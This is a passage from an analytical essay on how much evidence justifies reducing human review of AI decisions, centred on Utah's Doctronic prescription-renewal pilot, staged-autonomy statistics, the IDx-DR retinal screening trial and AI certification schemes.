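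Ryan illustrates the distinction between reliance and trust with a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him while the sanctions last, but they don't trust him. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* likewise says that medical AI systems can be reliable but not trustworthy.

Ryan uses the word "reliance" for trust in the sense of being willing to let a system decide. The disagreement is partly about words, but he thinks the words matter because calling a machine trustworthy takes responsibility away from the people who make and use it. He thinks trust belongs with those people and their organisations. In an example he takes from his opponents, users of the auction site eBay rely on its algorithms and trust the company.

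The philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that when a machine learns and acts by itself, nobody controls it well enough to be fairly blamed for what it does. If that is right, there may be no suitable person to trust either. Ryan answers that companies have always been responsible for the products they release, and that it would be absurd for a carmaker to deny responsibility for a crash because its software made the decision. He thinks it would be good if this responsibility made companies more cautious. His paper covers only narrow AI, built for specific tasks, because he considers general AI speculative.

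A more practical objection is that Ryan's view doesn't help the manager decide. A supplier with good intentions can sell a system that makes bad renewals. Ryan could reply that this is a question of reliance, which evidence of performance should settle. But some of that evidence comes from the supplier, which knows when the software changed, which faults other clinics have reported and whether the test requests were in the training data. The manager therefore has to judge whether the supplier would tell him about a fault that could lose it the contract.

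### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

People have long had to judge experts whose work they can't check. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe, and lists five kinds of evidence the novice can use. Each kind has a counterpart for an AI system.

| Evidence about an expert | Counterpart for an AI system | Where the comparison breaks down |
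|---|---|---|
| Arguments the expert gives | Explanations of its decisions | A language model can sound fluent whether or not it is right |
| Agreement of other experts | Peer evidence | Several products may run on the same model |
| Appraisal by credentialing bodies | Certification | An update may replace the version that passed |
| Interests and biases | Liability, and what the supplier stands to gain | The supplier has interests; the system has no career to protect |
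| Track record | The record | Skill at one task says less about the next |

A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's technical claims are true. Goldman suggests she can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, and take this as a sign of the first expert's greater expertise. He warns against giving much weight to quick, smooth replies, which a well-coached witness can also give. The warning applies even more to language models, which reply smoothly to almost anything.

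Goldman uses probabilities to show that a second opinion adds support only if it is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Suppose a system approves 99% of safe renewals and 10% of unsafe ones. Its approval multiplies the odds that a renewal is safe by 9.9. If a second system is equally good and its errors are independent, two approvals multiply the odds by about 98. If the second simply copies the first, the figure stays at 9.9, however many copies agree. For a case in between, suppose that, of the renewals the first approved, the second approves 99% of the safe ones and 80% of the unsafe ones. Its agreement multiplies the odds by a further 1.24, for a total of about 12.

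Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since examiners certify people who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners accept. As evidence of bias, he cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs. In that study, 5% of the research sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of the research with non-profit sponsors. A clinic should expect similar pressure on a supplier's own tests. Liability might reduce that pressure by making failures expensive, but it could also give the supplier a reason to hide them.

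Goldman thinks the track record may be the novice's best evidence. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will know. Someone whose predictions keep coming true must know something, even if nobody else understands how they do it. It is rarely so clear whether a prescription renewal was right. A patient may stay well after a bad renewal or fall ill after a good one, so the record depends on the pharmacist's judgement.

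He adds that lucky guesses are unlikely when a question has many possible answers, such as which of thousands of medicines will help a patient. A renewal request has only a few possible answers. If one request in 200 deserved a refusal, a program that approved everything would still have a 29% chance of handling 250 requests without a mistake. The manager should therefore ask how many requests the system correctly refused and, if there were too few, add some that it ought to refuse.

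Goldman calls his conclusion mixed, and *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more doubtful that novices can improve their judgement in this way. The manager is better off than Goldman's novice because he employs a pharmacist who can judge the renewals herself. Without her, he would have to rely on the other four kinds of evidence, and the supplier has some influence over all of them.

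### What explanations and a look inside can add

Some explanations can reveal that a good record rests on a bad reason. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network trained on hospital records gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of dying than other patients. The hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment kept more of them alive. The network was right about patients who received that treatment, but if a hospital had used the network's scores to decide who could go home, asthma patients could have died. More tests on the same hospitals' records would not have exposed the danger, because the asthma patients in those records had received intensive care.

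The researchers preferred a less accurate model that let them see and correct the weight it gave to asthma. Large neural networks rarely allow this. Tools can show which features counted most in a decision, but a small change elsewhere in the data may produce quite different weights. A feature may also predict an outcome without causing it. Another hospital model associated a negative cocaine test with a higher chance of readmission, which gave doctors no guidance on what to do. According to a paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, such tools contribute to trust but do not give sufficient reason for it.

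Researchers have also begun to look inside the networks. In the June 2025 revision of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby note recent progress in linking concepts a network has learned to clusters of its artificial neurons, but they judge this still some way from the understanding that assurance requires. Suppose researchers found a cluster in the clinic's system that became active whenever a file mentioned kidney disease. They would know that the system registers the disease, but not that it takes the disease into account in every renewal. They could switch the cluster off and see whether the decisions changed, but they would learn this only for the requests they tried, so inspection would leave some cases untested, as the record does.

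For now, explanations and inspection give the manager better grounds for refusing autonomy than for granting it. One clear sign that the system ignores kidney results would be enough to keep the pharmacist at work, but finding no such sign might only mean that nobody looked in the right place.

When a language model writes out its reasons, the manager can test them. If the stated reason for refusing a renewal is that the patient's potassium was too high, the pharmacist can set the potassium to a normal value in a copy of the file and rerun the request several times. If the system still refuses every time, potassium was not the deciding factor, and she has reason to doubt its other explanations. If it now approves, potassium matters for this patient, and she can try the same change on patients who differ from him in age, kidney function and medicines.

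## Removing human review in stages

The manager can use staged autonomy for renewals, which means removing human review step by step as set amounts of evidence accumulate. Medical educators already do this with trainees, and Utah has been trying it since January 2026 with an AI system that renews prescriptions.

### Rules to write down first

The manager should first write down which decisions the plan covers. For his clinic, these might be renewals of 40 named medicines for adults, under one version of the software. He also needs a definition of failure that separates a dangerous renewal from a lesser mistake, such as sending a simple request to a doctor. The table shows a plan he could adopt. It lists how many decisions in a row must pass without a dangerous renewal before he can claim, with 95% confidence, that the system makes fewer than one dangerous renewal in 100, and later fewer than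 one in 1,000.

| Stage | What the pharmacist reads | What moves the system forward | What holds it or moves it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before action | Every decision, before it takes effect | 299 decisions with no dangerous renewal | A dangerous renewal, until someone finds the cause |
| Review afterwards | Every decision, by the end of the day | 2,995 decisions with no dangerous renewal | A dangerous renewal or a new software version |
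| Sampling | A random tenth, plus every renewal of a riskier medicine | No further stage | The same events, or more lesser mistakes than a set limit |

With 250 cases that count, the clinic is 49 short of leaving the first stage.

Reviewing a decision afterwards protects the patient only if someone can still act on it. A pharmacist who checks renewals at the end of each day may be able to cancel a bad one before the patient collects the pills. If she checks a month later, she can only add the mistake to the record. Sampling protects few patients directly, since a reviewer who reads a tenth of the renewals misses about nine in ten of the bad ones. Its main use is to estimate how often the system fails.

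The manager should also decide in advance how a failure will affect the count. Starting again from zero after each failure eventually lets a poor system through. A system that makes a dangerous renewal 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of handling its first 299 requests without one. But if the clinic restarts the count after every failure, the same system will handle 299 in a row safely after about 1,900 requests on average, or little more than six months' work. If the manager wants to tolerate one failure, he could plan from the start for 473 requests with no more than one dangerous renewal. A system that fails 1% of the time would also have only a 5% chance of passing that test.

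### Confidence bootstrapping

Confidence bootstrapping extends a system's operation only as far as its record so far supports. The system runs for a limited period, and if nothing goes wrong, the longer record justifies a longer period. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini set out the mathematics of this method for self-driving cars in 2021.

The clinic's manager could use conservative Bayesian inference to set the length of each stage. Suppose he wants at least a 97% chance that the next stage contains no failure. If he was 90% confident beforehand that the system never fails, 250 clean cases justify a stage of another 250. If those are also clean, the next stage can be 500 cases, and if that is clean, the one after can be 1,000. If he was only 50% confident, the same 250 cases justify a stage of just 25, and he needs about eight such steps to double the record. If he had no prior confidence that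 the system never fails, the method doesn't let him start.

Only decisions that someone has checked add to the record. If the clinic lets 250 renewals go out and the pharmacist reads a tenth of them, the record grows by 25. The 97% applies to one stretch at a time. Over many stretches, the chance that the system never fails could be as low as the 90% he started with.

A longer stretch means more requests of the same kind, so a new group of medicines would need its own record.

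### What Utah and Doctronic agreed

Doctronic, a company that runs a health chatbot and a telehealth service, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed a contract in October 2025. The contract, still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, suspends enforcement of some licensing rules for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more months.

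Patients prove their identity and photograph their pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a doctor. It may not start a medicine, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. The agreement lists about 190 medicines that the system may renew.

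Part 3C of Schedule B sets out three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, licensed physicians review every renewal decision before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. The company also analyses the cases passed to doctors every quarter and the system's overall performance every year.

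Press accounts describe a stricter rule than the agreement does. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which drew on a Politico report, says doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) also puts the threshold at 250 requests for each group of medicines. The phases in the agreement count patients overall and do not mention classes. The Office's director can amend the plan in writing, so the state and the company may have adopted the stricter count later.

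The agreement's list sorts the medicines into at least nine classes, so requiring 250 reviews per class would take at least 2,250 reviews before every class had left the first phase. Under an overall count, a risky class could leave the first phase almost untested. If one patient in 50 asked for a blood thinner, the first 250 patients would include about five such requests. Five cases without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

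The agreement also names benchmarks but sets no passing scores. In the first phase, the benchmarks are the share of requests the AI approves, the share of its decisions that doctors agree with, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy. The second phase adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, and the third adds patient satisfaction and speed. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before the second phase, but gives no figure. State officials can change or cancel the pilot at any time, but no result obliges them to return it to an earlier phase, so nobody could tell in advance whether, say, 91% agreement would be good enough.

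### What 250 or 1,250 reviews can detect

Suppose the system makes a serious error once in 1,000 renewals, and each patient makes one request.

| Decisions reviewed | Chance of seeing no serious error | Upper limit on the error rate if reviewers see none |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (first phase) | 78% | 1.2% |
| 1,250 (first and second phases) | 29% | 0.24% |
| 2,995 | 5% | 0.1% |

The first phase can catch a system that makes serious errors in 1% of renewals, since there would be only an 8% chance of finding none in 250 reviews. But a system that makes them in 0.1% of renewals would have nearly a 30% chance of passing both phases with no serious errors found.

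The second phase has a 63% chance of including at least one such error, though the prescription will already have gone to the pharmacy when the error is found. In the third phase, such errors become hard to find. If the system handled 1,000 renewals a month, it would make about one serious error a month, and doctors who read 5–10% of renewals would see one every 10 to 20 months on average.

Whether one in 1,000 is acceptable also depends on how often doctors make the same errors.

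### What the published figures show

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's figures for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It passed the other 28% to a doctor, who judged 69% of these escalations appropriate and the rest overcautious. For every 100 requests, that is about 66 renewal recommendations the doctor agreed with, 6 the doctor did not agree with, 19 appropriate escalations and 9 overcautious ones.

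| What the AI did | What the doctor thought | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information, such as a blood test | 6 |
| Passed to a doctor | Appropriate | 19 |
| Passed to a doctor | Overcautious | 9 |

Doctors supported renewal in 91% of the cases where the AI recommended it, but thought the AI too cautious in only 31% of the cases it passed on. This suggests that the AI's sorting has some value.

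Percentages are hard to weigh without the number of recommendations, because 9% of 180 would be about 16 cases, while 9% of 50 would be four or five. Their meaning also depends on the definition of failure. If a renewal counts as a failure whenever the doctor wanted more information first, the system failed on 9% of its recommendations and never came close to a clean run, but if only harm to a patient counts, it may not have failed at all. In *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, its page about the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents in about the first three months. Doctronic had analysed the disagreements using a published risk scale, and none ranked higher than "minor-to-moderate risk". That is mildly reassuring, though Doctronic was assessing its own system.

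On 22 October, KUER, a public radio station in Utah, published later figures that Doctronic had reported to the state, this time with counts. According to Nonalgorithmic, the company received 2,317 refill requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. That is about a quarter, much lower than the 72% in the earlier figures. The percentages may have different denominators, since some patients could have given up or failed the identity check before the AI made a recommendation.

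Ten volunteer clinicians are reviewing the results for the state. Thirteen of the reviewed renewals raised safety concerns, and both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI on them. Calculating a rate requires knowing how many renewals the physicians reviewed. If they read every renewal the AI completed, the rate is at least 2%, and if they read only 200, it is 6.5%. If all 13 were serious errors, either rate would be more than 20 times the one in 1,000 in the calculation above. Some may not have been serious errors, and a doctor may have stopped some before they reached a pharmacy. However, the 13 exclude any renewal to which only one of the two physicians objected.

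Doctronic claims 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Its figure may differ from the state's 91% because Doctronic measured different months or counted requests for more information differently. The company's original proposal said its treatment plans matched those of clinicians 99.2% of the time. That figure came from a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, a different task from renewing prescriptions, and Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study.

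It is also unclear whether doctors still review every renewal in the pilot. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* advertises authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop". But in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, published by the Associated Press on 6 July, Perrone (2026) reported that doctors reviewed every order in the initial phase and that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The September figures don't show whether it has done so, because a renewal that the AI "completed" could still have needed a doctor's approval.

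A plan must also define what it counts. The agreement refers to patients "processed through the system". The pilot could have passed its 1,250th patient by September if that includes everyone who makes a request, but the total was below 600 if it includes only people whose renewals the AI completed. At the slower pace, the second phase alone would take more than 15 months, longer than the agreement's original term.

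### Why agreement is not correctness

A doctor and an AI system can agree and both be wrong, just as the clinic's pharmacist would approve a bad renewal if the file left out a heart drug. If 5% of renewals were wrong because of missing information, the doctor and the system could agree on every renewal and still be wrong about 5% of them.

This is a realistic concern in Utah, where doctors judged whether renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. Jaiswal and colleagues criticised the pilot on this point in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026. Nonalgorithmic reports that they found nothing in the public materials to show that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote. A doctor who asks for a blood test has noticed missing information, so the 9% of recommendations that led to such requests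 may be the most informative part of the state's data.

In the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, officials reported that reviewing doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is a sensible benchmark, and the result is good evidence that the AI resembles another doctor with the same file. It doesn't show that the AI or the doctors are right, or that the AI's mistakes are no worse than a doctor's when they disagree.

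To measure correctness, the state could have doctors judge a random sample of renewals using the patients' full medical records, without seeing the AI's recommendations. It could also follow the patients until their next renewal. This would cost more than the current reviews, but a few hundred such cases would reveal errors that thousands of ordinary reviews would miss.

### The memorandum on health records

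In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered whether Doctronic should need access to patients' health records. One of its three options was to change nothing. The strictest would let the AI renew a prescription only if it could retrieve the patient's record or the patient agreed to a free video appointment. The Office preferred a less strict rule that has Doctronic recommend these steps and record the reason if the patient declines.

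The memorandum's main argument is that ordinary care often falls short of the strict rule. Doctors approve refills from a queue with little individual review, telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients they have never seen, and Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill from their own files. By one estimate in the memorandum, 22% of Utah adults have no primary-care provider. A strict rule could leave some of them without their medicine, which is also dangerous.

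The Office concedes that the comparison is imperfect. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and past results matter most in the long-term treatment that Doctronic handles. Two of the Office's other arguments are weaker. The first is that the approved list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But later in the same memorandum, the Office asks for test results before the AI renews certain blood thinners, and for a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure medicine. The list also includes metformin, and the memorandum describes kidney results as relevant to that drug. The second argument is that doctors already review every renewal in the first phase. That review will end if the pilot succeeds, and it does little to make up for missing information when the doctor can't see the records either.

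The softer rule could still produce useful evidence. When patients share their records, doctors could judge each renewal twice, first without the records and then with them, and count how often the decision changes. Patients who agree to share may differ from those who refuse, but the state would at least have an estimate of how much the missing information matters.

The memorandum also proposes tighter rules for particular medicines. The Office wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. Patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which reduce clotting, would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, and a worrying answer would send the request to a doctor. They would also see a doctor at about 90 days and have a doctor's review twice a year after that. These rules are closer to staged autonomy than a single count of 250 is, because the amount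 of human review depends on the risk of the medicine.

### The licensing board's objections

Doctors on Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot after it had started. In a letter of 20 April, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The members argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without one may spend months or years on outdated treatment. Some members had said at a meeting in March that the pilot amounted to practising medicine without a licence (KUER, *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*, 2026). The chair, Alan Smith, feared that "nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths".

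The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day. It said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the plan now included many of their suggestions. It also argued that the pilot was already safe because a doctor reviewed every decision, and it invited the board to examine the data as they arrived.

Full review is a good reason to let the first phase continue rather than suspend it immediately, but the board was mainly worried about what would happen once doctors stopped approving each refill. The state's reply addresses that worry less well, because its phased plan doesn't set the results the tool must achieve to move to the next phase. In a joint letter to the board's chair, the American College of Physicians (ACP) also argued that agreement rates do not by themselves establish that the tool is safe for independent use.

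The board's position also has a weakness. If every refill needs a fresh judgement by a licensed clinician, no record, however good, could justify automation. Many refills don't get such a judgement today. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) defends the pilot and emphasises access and affordable care. The state can't yet show how large those benefits are, because it scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

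Some of the criticism led to changes. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor, had objected that the state planned no independent evaluation after deployment, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The state's slides for the board now list a third-party evaluation, better access to health records, clearer terms on liability and the removal of one drug, but HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that two drugs were removed.

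### Who answers for a bad renewal

Doctronic says its malpractice insurance holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. Mello explains in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not yet worked out how liability applies to systems like this. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue, but the company's terms of service may make that right hard to use.

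In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found that the terms denied any liability for malpractice and any doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. Because the service charges $4 a renewal, the cap would usually be $200. The Office proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. In August, Jaiswal and colleagues still described terms that capped damages and required individual arbitration. They also pointed out that a doctor who renews a prescription answers for it personally, whereas responsibility is now spread across the developer, a contracted doctor, the state, the pharmacy and the patient.

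### More companies, different thresholds

While Doctronic was still in its first phase, Utah approved a second company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric medicines. The state announced three more pilots on 5 October 2026, and Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that outside evaluators would take part. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on.

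Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes the three October pilots. Expect Fitness creates pelvic-floor exercise plans, August AI renews prescriptions for stable adults, and Nolla Health treats mild to moderate acne. Mello has warned of scope creep, in which approval for one limited use quickly leads to much wider use. Confidence bootstrapping would not justify approving these pilots based on Doctronic's record, which comes from another company's system and, in two of the three cases, a different task. But each new pilot begins with clinicians reviewing the AI's work, so the state is asking for new evidence.

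Nolla's system goes further than Doctronic's because it chooses a new treatment instead of renewing one that a doctor chose, but its thresholds for reducing human review are lower. HealthDay reports that a physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out and for the next 400 in weekly batches, then checks at least 10% each month. If the first 100 show no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 with no failures, it could be as high as 0.6%. These thresholds seem defensible for eight creams and gels whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but they would not be for blood thinners.

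The newer pilots also have some safeguards that Doctronic's agreement lacks. A physician chosen by the licensing board oversees Nolla's reviews, whereas Doctronic's agreement requires only that the reviewers be licensed. August AI and Expect Fitness need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. But August AI checks its requests against the same Surescripts data as Doctronic, so its reviewers could also miss an abnormal blood test unless they can see more than that data.

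## Certification and licensing

Suppose the supplier of the clinic's system tells the manager that its product is certified. Certification is a statement by a body other than the developer that a system meets a specified standard within a specified scope. How much it should affect the manager's decision depends on what the certifier did that he couldn't do himself.

A certifier can run tests that are too large for one clinic. Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 takes roughly 30,000 cases, which a certifier could collect from many clinics' old requests and pay pharmacists to judge. It can also inspect records that a supplier would rarely show a customer, such as a list of known faults, and state which patients, equipment and software version its findings apply to. After the sale, it can keep testing and collect fault reports from every customer. A certifier that does none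 of this adds no evidence beyond the 250 cases the pharmacist checked.

### Products, organisations and decision-makers

Unlike a product certificate, which covers one system, some certificates cover the company that makes it. ISO 42001, for example, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, the main audit takes from three to more than nine days, which auditors spend reading documents and meeting the people responsible. They check that the company assesses risks, measures performance and corrects problems. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) describes a companion standard with rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest.

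An audit like this gives some evidence of whether the supplier would tell its customers about a fault and fix it, but it doesn't measure how often the clinic's system makes a bad renewal. The manager needs to know both, so he shouldn't accept one kind of certificate in place of the other.

A licence permits a decision-maker to do a range of work. A doctor's licence covers many conditions that no examiner asked about. Licensing an AI system this broadly would be much riskier, because its skill at one task is a poor guide to its skill at another.

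### The IDx-DR trial

IDx-DR was the first autonomous AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to make a diagnosis. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested it at ten US primary care practices, enrolling 900 adults with diabetes who had no previous diagnosis of retinopathy.

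Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. The software then reported whether it had found more than mild retinopathy, or that the images were too poor to judge. At the same visit, a certified photographer took wider, three-dimensional images and a scan of the retina. Expert readers in Wisconsin graded these without knowing the software's result. Both the software's result and the readers' grade were available for 819 people.

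| Readers' verdict | Software found disease | Software did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| Mild or none | 65 | 556 | 621 |

The software's sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease that it detected, was 87%. Its specificity, the share of patients without the disease that it cleared, was 90%, or 91% after a planned correction for having recruited extra high-risk patients. The targets, which the company had discussed with the FDA beforehand, were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

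The system beat its 85% sensitivity target, but its true sensitivity could still be lower, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%. The trial's formal test ruled out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. A buyer who read only that the system had beaten its target could easily think the trial had proved more than this.

A system that misses one diseased patient in eight would fail any plan that allowed no errors. But most of the cases the software missed were less serious. Judged by the photographs, it caught 37 of the 38 patients whose sight was under threat, including all 16 with the most advanced form of the disease, though that result is still compatible with missing up to 17% of such patients. Existing care also misses many cases. In earlier studies that used the same grading scale, eye specialists who examined patients directly caught 33%, 34% and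 73% of cases, and fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. Those specialists examined different patients, so the comparison is rough, but the software would have to be much worse than it looks to be worse than no examination.

The software missed 13% of cases, while an almost identical version had missed 3% in a laboratory study. Abràmoff and his co-authors attribute part of the increase to photographs taken by novices and to a less selected group of patients. They also point out that the experts in the laboratory study judged the same images as the software, so the experts could not see disease that those images didn't show. The clinic's pharmacist has the same limitation when she reads the same file as the system.

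IDx, the company that made the system, paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software before the trial began, held the results and kept IDx away from both until the data were final. The researchers also recalculated the results as if the software had been wrong about all 40 patients whom the readers had not completely graded. Sensitivity would have fallen to 80.7% and specificity to 89.8%, which would still have passed the formal test.

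### What the FDA authorised, and what happened next

The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018, three months after the company applied. According to the agency's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018), the FDA reviewed version 2.0.0 and limited its use to one model of camera and to adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It also examined the software's design, its security and an analysis of what could go wrong. In a separate test on 24 people, results agreed 99.6% of the time across different operators and cameras of that model. The clinic's manager could not have done most of this for his own system.

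For this type of device, the FDA requires companies to have a good reason for treating several samples from one patient as independent. Without one, five requests from each of 50 patients would not count as 250 separate cases.

The warnings matter as much as the approval. Clinics must not use IDx-DR to look for glaucoma or other eye diseases, and they must retest or refer any patient for whom it gives no result. In the trial, 10 of the 33 people whose images the software could not use had more than mild retinopathy, and a clinic that simply sent them home would have missed those cases. The trial also excluded people with blurred vision, floaters or persistent loss of vision, but the short statement of the device's intended use does not mention symptoms. A buyer who read only that statement might use the software on patients unlike those in the trial.

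The product is now called LumineticsCore (*Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*). Its manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review. Autonomous eye exams can also reach people who would otherwise go without one. In the randomised ACCESS trial, an autonomous AI system raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*.

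Neither finding is about accuracy. Measuring accuracy in routine use requires someone to check patients whom the software cleared. In the IDx-DR trial, 4% of cleared patients had the disease. Heydon and colleagues did such a study for a competing product, EyeArt, using 30,405 consecutive screening episodes from England's national programme, and found a sensitivity of 95.7% for disease that needed referral. That result does not establish the sensitivity of LumineticsCore, which is different software and was tested against a different reference standard.

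### Software that changes after approval

A certificate for version 2.0.0 is not evidence about a version that behaves differently. The FDA therefore required IDx to specify in writing how large a change would require a new submission. In 2021, the company obtained clearance for an update without new clinical data, relying on software tests, a study of whether untrained staff could use the new interface, and the original trial (Innolitics, 2021). By 2022, the analysis software had reached version 2.3.0 (Innolitics, 2022).

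The company did run a new study when it moved to a handheld camera. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the study, which took place at eight primary care practices in 2023. The new camera takes one image of each eye instead of two and captures less of the retina. Asking for a study with new patients seems sensible here, because the camera gives the software different information. A new screen layout, by contrast, mainly affects whether staff can take good pictures, which a usability study can test.

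Going back to the regulator for every significant change is slow, and it may discourage a company from fixing faults. The FDA addresses this with the predetermined change control plan, which it reviews along with the original product. The company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what risks they carry. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission, provided each one passes the agreed tests. Changes outside the plan still need review.

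A plan for the clinic's system might let the supplier retrain it on newer prescriptions if the new version handled 299 unseen requests without a dangerous renewal. It would not let the supplier add blood thinners to the list of medicines. The plan should also limit how many attempts the supplier gets. If the supplier tries ten versions that each make a dangerous renewal 1% of the time, using new requests for each, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The supplier should have to report every attempt, including failures.

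Change control plans are harder to write for products built on another company's language model, because the product's supplier can't describe changes it doesn't control. The supplier could ask for a fixed version of the model, but that only works while the other company keeps that version available.

### Europe, cars and AI agents

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment before selling it. For many uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, the developer can do the assessment itself. That is not certification in the sense used here, since no outside body has checked the system. An independent organisation called a notified body assesses AI in products that already need outside approval, including many medical devices. A substantial change requires a new assessment, but the Act exempts changes that the developer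 planned and assessed at the start, much as the FDA does.

In July 2026, the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, requires the developer to write a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a particular use, with evidence for each step. It does not set a required number of miles or a driving test. It lists many hazards that the developer must address, and an independent assessor checks the argument. Philip Koopman, who criticised the idea of a driving test for cars, led the drafting.

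A safety case suits self-driving cars because road tests are too short to show a very low death rate, and developers can add evidence from simulation, analysis of the design and monitoring after release. But a safety case can be thorough and still wrong if both the developer and the assessor overlooked an important hazard. Two assessors may also disagree about whether the evidence is good enough, whereas anyone can check whether a score of 87% passes a threshold of 85%.

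AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents launched in 2025 by a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser counts more than 50 requirements in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. The certification involves a yearly audit and quarterly technical tests.

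Schellman, the first audit firm to offer the AIUC-1 audit, explains the process in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). The company seeking certification first chooses which agents to submit. AIUC's staff look for gaps and help the company close them, then try to make the agents leak data, use tools without permission or produce harmful output. Finally, an audit firm reviews the evidence. The process usually takes four to eight weeks. BSI also offers the audit (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*), and in June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) added the certificate to a public registry, where buyers can look up which providers hold it.

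Attacks of this kind are useful for testing an agent that works on the open web, where someone may try to trick it. The clinic would learn less from them about how an agent handles honest requests from patients with complicated files. Zeltser also warns that a company can meet some of the safety and society requirements with documents alone.

| Route | What the assessor judges | Who assesses it | After a change |
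|---|---|---|---|
| FDA authorisation | One device for one stated use | The regulator | New submission for significant changes, unless an agreed plan covers them |
| EU conformity assessment | A high-risk system against legal requirements | The developer or a notified body, depending on the use | New assessment for substantial changes not planned at the start |
| UL 4600 | The argument that a vehicle is safe | An independent assessor | The developer revises the argument |
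| AIUC-1 | An agent and the controls around it | AIUC and an audit firm | Tests each quarter and an audit each year |

### Licensing clinical AI like clinicians

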